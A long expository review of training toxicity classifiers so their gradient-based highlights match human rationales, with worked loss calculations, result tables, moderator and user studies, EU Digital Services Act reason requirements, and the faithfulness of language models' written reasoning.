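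The gradients depend only on the text and the classifier's parameters, so changing the saliency map for a given text requires changing the classifier. Training uses a second round of differentiation to find how each parameter affects the gradients, then adjusts the parameters until the gradients fit the marked words better. But the classifier may not rely on those words any more than before, because a function's slope at a point can change a great deal while its values stay almost the same.

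### Fragmented highlights in Chinese

*ToxiTrace* uses this approach for Chinese, where highlights are especially hard to read. The usual Chinese versions of BERT treat every character as a token, but many words have two or more characters, and a single character is often ambiguous. In a comment about being ashamed to come from Yunnan province, an ordinary classifier highlighted only the second character of the word for "ashamed", which is like highlighting only "amed" in English. It also highlighted the word for "crude" and half of the word before it.

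### The training steps

Training begins with a warm-up on whole-comment labels, so that the classifier's gradients carry some information about toxicity. The software then computes a saliency score for each token:

sᵢ = ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∇ᵢ log p‖

Here p is the probability of the comment's label, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by the matching derivative. Gradient × input adds up these products, but this score takes the length of the vector they form, so it is never negative.

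Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, receives the comment, with its highest-scoring stretches of text as cues, and returns a list of short toxic spans. These spans become the training targets, so nobody has to mark words by hand.

Some of the worked examples in the instructions to Gemini count the names of groups as toxic. For a comment claiming that black people have guns and drugs, the example answer is "black people", "have guns" and "have drugs". The next step rewards the classifier for reacting strongly to "black people", which is the opposite of penalising identity terms. The experiments measure accuracy and the quality of the spans, neither of which would reveal an increase in false alarms on harmless comments about these groups.

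Next comes the gradient loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient norm of log p for token i. The ranking part compares every toxic token i with every other token j in the comment:

ranking loss = average over all pairs of max(0, gⱼ − gᵢ + 1)

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the toxic token's norm is at least 1 higher than the other token's. Suppose the norms in "Go home, you pathetic liar" are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 1.2. The norm of "pathetic" is more than 1 higher than those of the three harmless words, so its pairs add nothing. The norm of "liar" is also higher than all three, but by less than 1, so its pairs add 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.17.

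Training also penalizes harmless tokens whose norm is above the 15th percentile for the comment, which is 0.42 in the example. It penalizes toxic tokens whose norm is below a threshold of 1.1 times the highest norm in the comment, which makes the threshold 2.2 in the example. No token can reach this second threshold, so toxic tokens are always penalized, even "pathetic".

The fixed margin of 1 also interacts with the classifier's confidence. In a classifier with a single logit f, the gradient of log p for a toxic comment is:

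∇ᵢ log p = (1 − p) × ∇ᵢf

To satisfy the margin, the logit's gradient norms must differ by 10 at a probability of 0.9 and by 50 at 0.98. The loss therefore pushes the classifier to respond very steeply to toxic words, to become less confident, or both.

In a final component, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes arguments that each comment is toxic and arguments that it is normal. The classifier is trained to separate the two kinds of argument, which is meant to help it distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

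### Extracting contiguous spans

When the trained classifier labels a new comment toxic, the software computes the saliency scores again and looks for continuous spans. It first calculates the average score and the median change between neighbouring characters. A span starts where the score is above average and has just risen by more than the median change. It ends where the score falls steeply and then levels off or, if there is no such fall, at the last character with an above-average score. The software scans the comment in both directions and merges overlapping spans.

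Suppose eight characters score 1, 3, 9, 5, 6, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 3.5 and the median change is 2. A scan from the left opens a span at the 9 and closes it immediately, because the score falls steeply to 5 and then stops falling. A scan from the right opens a span at the 6, continues through the 5 and closes it at the 9. The merged span covers all three characters, while a rule that highlights the top 15 per cent of tokens would pick only the 9.

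### How well the spans match

The test set contained 2,533 toxic Chinese texts with marked spans. A predicted span counted as correct if more than half of it matched, a looser rule than the character-level F1 used in the English competition.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa, top 15% of tokens | 42.4 | 68.4 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary RoBERTa, integrated gradients, top 15% | 58.3 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
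| Ordinary RoBERTa, contiguous spans | 71.3 | 59.9 | 65.1 |
| Full training without the gradient loss | 75.9 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| Full training with the classifier's own cues as targets | 65.6 | 79.7 | 72.0 |
| Full training | 86.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

Half of the improvement in F1 from 52.3 to 77.9 came from extracting contiguous spans, which doesn't change the classifier. The other half depended on the gradient loss, without which F1 was no higher than 65.2. Integrated gradients did better than the ordinary saliency score when both used the top 15 per cent of tokens, but they were not tested with contiguous spans.

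Gemini supplied the training targets, so the score of 77.9 partly measures how well a small classifier can imitate Gemini. Such a classifier is still useful to a site with many comments, because it processed the test set in about two minutes, while Gemini took about an hour and a half. All the test texts were toxic, so these results don't show how often the method highlights words in harmless comments.

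Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 82.7 to 83.8 per cent on one Chinese dataset and from 82.7 to 83.6 per cent on another. On the first dataset, accuracy reached 83.2 per cent without the gradient loss, so that loss accounts for only part of the gain.

Other studies suggest that developers shouldn't count on such gains. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four types of language model to direct their attention weights to marked words, on six datasets that included HateXplain. The training sometimes helped on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. Rationales that were enough alone for a confident prediction were not especially useful for training.

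### What the masking test establishes

*ToxiTrace* also tests faithfulness by masking the extracted spans and measuring how far the predicted probability of toxicity falls. The drop was consistently larger for the fully trained classifier than for one trained only on labels. As a control, the researchers masked the same number of random tokens instead, and the fully trained classifier's average confidence rose from 0.887 to 0.902.

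The random-masking control partly addresses the objection that the score could fall because masked text is unfamiliar to the classifier. If mask tokens lowered the score by themselves, random masking would have lowered it too. The test is therefore good evidence that the trained classifier's output depends more on the highlighted spans than on random words.

This result is weaker evidence that the gradient loss made the explanations more faithful. The masked spans differed between the two classifiers, and one set may have been longer. The full training also included Gemini's arguments, so the gradient loss may not account for the whole difference. And even when masking the highlighted words causes a large fall, a word outside them may also have a strong influence.

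### English and Hinglish

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* compares four explanation methods as training targets, using HateXplain and about 6,400 posts in Hinglish. Its explanation error treats the human rationale r and the saliency map e as shares that each add up to 1:

explanation error = Σ rᵢ × ln(rᵢ / eᵢ)

If annotators marked "pathetic" and "liar", each word's share is 0.5. A map that gives them 0.4 and 0.1 has an error of 0.92, and one that gives each 0.5 has an error of 0. This loss controls how saliency is divided among the words but not how large the gradients are, which the margin in *ToxiTrace* does control.

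The table shows the results on HateXplain. Token F1 measures agreement with the annotators, and the last two columns give the fall in confidence after deleting the highlighted words. The researchers selected words by either taking a fixed number or applying a cut-off to the scores.

| Method | Token F1, fixed number | Token F1, cut-off | Fall, fixed number | Fall, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
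| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Attention matched the annotators' labels best, while deleting the words identified with integrated gradients reduced confidence most. But each row describes a different classifier, trained with the same method that was later used to explain it. Integrated gradients may be better at finding influential words, or training with it may produce a classifier that depends on fewer words. Scoring all four methods on all four classifiers would distinguish between these explanations.

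The study gives no explanation scores for a classifier trained without the extra loss, so it can't show that the training improved the explanations. The ranking of the saliency methods also depended on how the researchers selected words. On the Hinglish posts, gradient × input caused a larger fall than integrated gradients when they selected a fixed number of words (0.68 against 0.41), but a smaller fall when they used a cut-off (0.54 against 0.82).

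*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* compares ordinary BERT with a version in which one of the 144 attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, was trained to match HateXplain's rationales. Training raised agreement with the annotators, measured by IoU-F1, from 0.130 to 0.539. Deleting the highlighted words had no more effect than before (comprehensiveness went from 0.447 to 0.417), but those words alone were now enough to preserve the prediction (sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013).

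One of the study's examples is "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Ordinary BERT gave its highest attention weights to "you", "go" and "back", while the trained model gave its highest to "hate" and "all". The paper presents this as an improvement because annotators had marked those words. But the speaker denies hating all immigrants, and many readers would say the offensive part is "go back".

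Developers also have to decide which annotators' marks to use. Muscato and colleagues report that HateXplain's annotators had an agreement score of 0.49 on which words to mark, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They trained one version of this attention model on majority-vote rationales and another on rationales that preserved the disagreement. The two versions' highlights overlapped by only 0.42 on average.

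### Gaps between demographic groups

Highlights can match annotators' markings more closely for posts about some groups than others. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* measures this gap on HateXplain as the difference in average AUPRC between the groups with the best and worst agreement. AUPRC measures how consistently the words annotators marked rank above unmarked ones.

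The study trains RoBERTa with an extra output that predicts which words annotators marked, and with an adversary, a small network that learns to identify the group from RoBERTa's internal representation of the post. RoBERTa learns to make this identification difficult. The table shows the results for integrated gradients.

| Training | Average AUPRC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
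| With marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With the adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on marked words improved overall agreement more than the adversary did, but it was less effective at narrowing the gap between groups. A developer who wants equally plausible explanations for every group therefore can't rely on rationales alone. It is unclear how large any gain in accuracy was, because the paper gives 69.2 per cent for ordinary RoBERTa in one comparison and 74.8 per cent in another.

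This method never directly optimises the integrated gradients scores used in the evaluation, so the better agreement suggests that the classifier itself changed, although the improvement was small.

### Truer or only more agreeable

Training can make a saliency map more accurate by changing the classifier to match it. If a classifier learns to rely on "idiot" instead of "gay", a map that highlights "idiot" becomes both plausible and faithful. But training could also change the map while the classifier depends on "gay" as much as before, as with penalties on identity terms.

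A classifier's saliency maps can change while its predictions stay the same. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by merging a classifier with a second network that dominated its gradients without affecting its predictions. The second network could make saliency maps highlight only unimportant words such as "the". This manipulation was deliberate, so it doesn't show that ordinary training on rationales has the same effect.

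In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers so that the words highlighted by one explanation method matched human rationales, the words people had marked as evidence for the label. They then examined the classifiers with other explanation methods. If a classifier really relies more on the marked words, those methods should highlight them more too.

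The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX are both tracing methods, and the training used neither. "Strict" training requires the explanation error to stay close to the lowest value the researchers could reach. The last two columns give classification F1 on short review sentences like those in the training data and on full-length film reviews.

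| Training | Attention | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, sentences | F1, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Gradient × input | 44.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Gradient × input, strict | 63.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Training with attention greatly improved the attention map but hardly affected most of the other maps. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had satisfied the loss in its last layer, the only one the loss measured, and kept using unmarked words in earlier layers. Classification of full-length reviews still improved, so better classification doesn't prove that a model relies more on the marked words.

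Gradient × input depends on the whole network, so a training target based on it is harder to satisfy superficially. Training with ordinary weighting had little effect. Strict training made every method highlight the marked words more, which is good evidence that the classifier had changed. However, F1 on full-length reviews fell by 15 points and varied widely between runs.

*ToxiTrace* reports large changes in its gradients without this loss of accuracy. Its training loss, language and task are different, so the results don't contradict each other. But it applies integrated gradients, LIME and attention only to the classifier trained on labels. Running them on the fully trained classifier would be an easy first check.

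For a more direct test, researchers could plant an invented token such as "#0" in the training data so that it predicts the toxic label, and leave it out of the marked spans. They would then train two classifiers that differ only in the gradient loss, and test both by deleting the same words from the same comments.

Suppose that, without the gradient loss, "#0" has the highest saliency in a comment and deleting it lowers the toxicity score from 0.95 to 0.30. If the gradient loss moves "#0" to the bottom of the ranking but deleting it still lowers the score to 0.30, the saliency map looks more plausible but reflects the classifier's behavior less accurately. If deleting "#0" now lowers the score only to 0.90, and deleting the real insult has a larger effect than before, the classifier has largely stopped using the shortcut and the token's low ranking is accurate.

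## What highlights do for users, moderators and appeals

Highlights could show commenters what to change, help moderators review posts faster, or show people why a platform removed their posts. Most experiments with users and moderators used highlights from attention, LIME or human annotators. Their results may also apply to gradient-based highlights that mark similar words.

### Editing a comment until it passes

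*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for people whose comments a classifier has flagged. The tool runs a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition and shows the toxicity score as a bar that changes while the user types. Each word's underline gets darker as the word's attention weight rises. The tool also highlights a word in yellow if its weight is above 0.2 and a milder replacement would lower the comment's score. Hovering over the word shows the possible replacements.

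Wright and colleagues considered integrated gradients but chose attention. To compare the two, they marked the toxic words in 50 comments themselves and measured how well each method agreed with them. If X is the set of words the method highlights and Y is the set they marked:

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The average was 0.86 for integrated gradients and 0.87 for attention, a difference well within the margin of error. Attention was chosen because the tool has to keep up with typing, and attention took 0.10 seconds per batch of comments, compared with 1.88 for integrated gradients.

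Dividing by the smaller set inflates both methods' scores. Suppose people mark three words in a 20-word comment. A method that highlights only one of them scores 1/1 = 1, although it misses the other two. A method that highlights all 20 words scores 3/3 = 1, although 17 of its highlights are wrong. Their word-level F1 scores would be 0.50 and 0.26. The overlap is also undefined when either set is empty, as when nobody marks a word in a harmless comment, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

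The comparison may have favoured attention slightly, because Wright and colleagues tuned the attention cut-off by hand to fit human markings, then set the cut-off for integrated gradients at the same percentile of its own scores. The time difference applies only to integrated gradients. The gradient norm needs a single backward pass and would probably have been much faster, but they didn't test it.

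In a user study, 50 crowd workers each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor, watched a video about the tool, and edited four more with it. Afterwards, 78 per cent agreed the tool was easy to use, 70 per cent that it helped reduce toxicity, and 80 per cent that it helped them understand what gets a comment labelled as toxic. One of them typed "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow", which scored 2 per cent, and an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, which scored 100 per cent. That person learned about the classifier by trying sentences and watching the score, and doing so doesn't require highlights.

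Another 1,458 crowd workers rated the edited comments without knowing which came from the tool. The classifier still labelled 9.9 per cent of the ordinary edits as toxic, but only 2.4 per cent of the edits made with the tool. The human raters, however, were more likely to call the edits made with the tool toxic. Both kinds of edit kept the original meaning about 60 per cent of the time, so the raters' result was not due to ordinary editors changing the subject more often.

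People who edited without help sometimes made a comment worse, but they also turned some very toxic comments into mild ones. Both outcomes were less common with the tool. Someone who can see the score may stop editing as soon as it drops, and replacing one word may be enough to lower it even if the comment is still insulting. More faithful highlights could make this worse, because they would show the user more directly which words affect the score.

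The study can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the live score and the suggested replacements. All participants used the ordinary editor first, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

### Moderators and highlighted words

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on 480 crowd workers. Each worker read 48 Wikipedia comments and chose from four ranges to guess what share of a separate group of 54 people had called each one toxic. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it chose the correct range 37.5 per cent of the time.

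The highlights came from a network that learns to select the toxic words in a comment and then classifies the comment from those words alone. For comparison, some workers saw keyword highlights from a much simpler model that ignores context.

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Agreed with classifier | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
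| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Highlights did not significantly change accuracy, but workers who saw only highlights underrated toxic comments more often and overrated harmless ones less often. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the highlighted words and overlook the rest. Seeing the classifier's prediction made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights did not correct this. They did remove the extra time people needed to weigh up the prediction.

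The keyword highlights worked about as well as the others, even though they did not come from the classifier whose prediction people saw, so the time saved doesn't depend on highlights being faithful to that classifier.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, also measured how moderation affects the people who do it. They had 283 crowd workers judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hate speech against Asian people, half of them wrongly. Some workers saw LIME saliency maps, some saw a slightly altered tweet that the classifier would have passed, and the rest saw no explanation. On a scale from 6 to 30, negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points among workers who saw saliency maps and 3.4 points among those who saw no explanation.

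Nguyen and colleagues think the maps may have let people look at a few words without reading the whole tweet. That would explain the lower discomfort, but Carton and colleagues blame the same habit for missed toxicity.

The paper reports that people were significantly more accurate with saliency maps than with altered tweets. However, the printed averages, 47.6 and 46.5 per cent, differ by 1.1 percentage points, while the stated effect size would require a gap of about 3.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The main results include no significant gain in accuracy over having no explanation.

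### Labelled highlights and written explanations

Professional moderators know the rules better than crowd workers, so they have less to learn from an explanation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the text of the rule they supposedly broke, and a third with labelled highlights. For "immigrants are parasites", the labels identify "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

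The rule text had no effect on speed. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent of the average time, without reducing accuracy. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. All three had seen the labelled highlights first, so they may still have been getting used to the task. In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent preferred the labelled highlights.

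The labels came from human annotators because the best model for the task had an F1 of only 53 per cent. Calabrese and colleagues made 10 per cent of the explanations wrong and showed another 10 per cent with posts that broke no rule, but the explanations were still far more accurate than that model's. They did not test unlabelled highlights, so the time saving can't be credited to the highlighting alone. A saliency map could highlight both "immigrants" and "parasites", but a moderator would still have to work out how each word relates to the rule.

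Written explanations can help people recognise toxicity that has no obvious toxic word. *BiasX* (2023) uses explanations of about a sentence to state the prejudice a text implies. In an experiment with more than 450 people, these explanations helped participants recognise subtly toxic posts, which the paper contrasts with earlier results for highlighted words. Explanations that missed the implied prejudice could fail to help people's judgement or even harm it.

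*ComplLLM* (2026) trained a language model to write short cues about what an earlier judgement might have missed. In one experiment, 232 people read chatbot conversations and decided whether most annotators would call them toxic. They always saw the verdict of annotators from one demographic group. Accuracy was 49.8 per cent with only that verdict, 48.2 per cent when people also saw a strong model's prediction, and 60.9 per cent with the written cues. The cues describe the conversation and aren't meant to explain how a classifier scored it, so this is another case in which information helps people without being faithful to a classifier.

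Written explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the section of German criminal law that each post broke. One group had an assistant that suggested a single section with a short justification, another had an assistant that listed arguments for and against several sections, and a third had no help.

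Each person with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on another. When the advice was wrong, people chose the right section more often with the list of arguments than with the single suggestion. People decided faster with the single suggestion when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse. Sekwenz and colleagues did not test highlights, but a saliency map is more like the single suggestion because it presents the evidence for one answer.

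### Giving reasons for a removal

People often don't know why a platform has removed their post. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, describe users who are confused about what triggered a removal and leave in frustration. They also cite earlier work in which explanations made removals seem fairer. A wrong explanation can do this too, so perceived fairness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

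Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote the user's content or suspend the user's account. The duty applies if the service has the user's contact details, except in cases of deceptive bulk advertising. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a way for users to understand a decision and possibly challenge it.

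The table compares the required contents with what a saliency map can supply.

| The statement must include | What a saliency map supplies |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post | Words that may have affected the score, but no surrounding conversation and no information about reports |
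| Any use of automation, including whether software detected the post | A hint that a classifier scored the post, but not its threshold or whether a person made the decision |
| For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | No legal ground |
| For a breach of the platform's terms, the rule and why the content breaks it | No rule, though the highlighted words may illustrate the breach once someone has named the rule |
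| The ways to challenge the decision | Nothing |

A moderator rejected the earlier comment about the mayor because the discussion was about bus timetables. A saliency map that highlights "idiot" would lead the commenter to remove the insult and post again, and the moderator would reject the new version too. A better statement would be: "Our software flagged your comment as possibly toxic. A moderator then removed it under our rule against off-topic comments, because the discussion was about bus timetables." This statement uses nothing from a saliency map and, with information about how to appeal, would cover most of what Article 17 requires.

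Article 17 doesn't explicitly require the platform to disclose the classifier's score, the threshold or the words that affected the score. But the statement of reasons must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and it must allow the user to appeal effectively. If software removed a post without human involvement, the score and threshold are arguably among the facts behind the decision. In that case, a set of words whose removal would have brought the score below the threshold would be more useful to the user than a saliency map.

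Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform, although it exempts most micro and small companies. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. A saliency map could help the staff choose which words to replace before rerunning the classifier.

### Perspective API and its span scores

In principle, Perspective API could return scores for parts of a comment. A March 2020 version of Google's technical definition of the service includes an optional setting for these span scores, which the service returns "if the model is capable" of producing them. Each span score comes with two numbers that mark where the span begins and ends. Sites could also send back corrected scores for particular spans.

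The definition doesn't explain how the service calculates span scores. A sentence's score of 0.9 could be the classifier's score for that sentence alone, or the amount the sentence adds to the whole comment's score. "You are an idiot" might score 0.9 by itself but add almost nothing to the score of a comment that already contains three other insults. A site that didn't know the method couldn't tell its users what the number meant.

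Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

The closure also affects anyone who needs to explain an old decision. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users choose a fixed version. They cite a test in which researchers rescored a collection of texts with a later version. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. A site that rescores a comment during an appeal may therefore be using a different classifier from the one that flagged it, and after the closure it won't be able to use Perspective at all. A site that expects appeals should record the score, threshold and model version for each decision when it is made.

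### Language models that write out reasons

Some sites are replacing Perspective with general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, a user asks whether to switch to one, and another recommends Discourse's AI and automation features. One participant complains that an older version of Google's Gemini Flash was not good enough for their community. The thread does not show how common such replacements are.

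Platforms still need human moderators, even with language models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that fully automated moderation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech, in every language it examined. In its simulations, software that selected posts for human review could prevent most engagement with hateful posts. But this would take more moderators than platforms report having, so anything that saves moderators time matters.

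Unlike a saliency map, a language model can write a reason that names a rule. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators rate such reasons for hate speech in English, French and Greek. The English and French reasons scored around 4 or higher out of 5 for both content and fluency, and the Greek ones scored lower. When the system misclassified a text, it could still write a fluent reason for its mistake, although annotators rated the content lower. They also noted that the reasons sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

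### Gradients when a model reasons before it answers

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared 1,854 people with six language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The people and models chose which of two posts was more likely to break a policy resembling that of the social network X.

Gradients are harder to interpret for such models because the comment can affect the answer in two ways. The model reads the comment when it produces its answer, but it also reads its own reasoning, which depends on the comment. Let c be the comment and r a possible reasoning text. The probability that the model answers "toxic" is a sum over every reasoning text it could write:

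p(toxic | c) = Σ p(r | c) × p(toxic | c, r)

The gradient with respect to the comment's embeddings has two parts:

∇p(toxic | c) = Σ p(r | c) × ∇p(toxic | c, r) + Σ p(toxic | c, r) × ∇p(r | c)

The part with ∇p(toxic | c, r) is the comment's direct effect on the answer with the reasoning held fixed, and the part with ∇p(r | c) is its effect through the reasoning. An ordinary saliency map for the final answer is computed with the generated reasoning as fixed text, so it leaves out the effect through the reasoning.

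Suppose a model always writes either "This insults someone" or "This breaks no rule" before classifying a comment. It then answers "toxic" with probability 0.99 after the first sentence and 0.01 after the second, whatever the comment contains. The model writes the first sentence 95 per cent of the time if the comment includes "idiot" and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

Deleting "idiot" lowers the overall probability of "toxic" from 0.941 to 0.059. Yet the gradient of the answer at "idiot" is zero, because once the model has written its reasoning, the answer depends only on that reasoning. A saliency map of the whole text would highlight "insults" in the model's reasoning. A deletion test that kept the old reasoning would also show no effect, so researchers must have the model reason again after each deletion.

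Computing the full gradient is rarely practical, because a model can write an enormous number of reasoning texts. Software can estimate it from a sample of them, but the estimate may vary widely between samples. Alternatively, it can compute a map for each word of the reasoning, showing which words in the comment made that word more likely, but a moderator would then have 300 maps to read for 300 words of reasoning. Sites that use a language model through a commercial service usually can't compute any of these gradients, just as outsiders couldn't for Perspective.

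### Whether written reasons are more faithful

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike a reason it writes afterwards. This is a possible advantage of written reasoning, and researchers can test for it by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In the two-sentence example, the reasoning would pass this test perfectly.

The reasoning could still fail to show why the model wrote it. Suppose the same model writes "This insults someone" in 60 per cent of its attempts at classifying "As a gay man I think the mayor is an idiot", but in only 20 per cent when "gay" is replaced with "tall". The probability of "toxic" is then 0.598 for the comment with "gay" and 0.206 for the one with "tall". A moderator who reads the reasoning would see a sensible remark about an insult in both cases, but wouldn't learn that "gay" nearly tripled the probability.

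The evidence from moderation doesn't show that written reasons are more faithful than saliency maps. *Explain the Flag* asked annotators how well each reason explained why the text was hate speech, which measures the quality of the argument, not whether the reason matched what had influenced the model. In the closest comparison, from Wang and colleagues' work on racial bias, language models' lists of influential words were a worse guide to biased predictions than gradient norms.

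A platform can check a written reason in much the same way as a highlight. If "idiot" appears in the reason, the platform can delete the word from the comment, have the model generate its reasoning and answer again, and compare the results over several runs. It should also change words that aren't in the reason, such as the name of a group, because a reason can be right about one influence and omit another.
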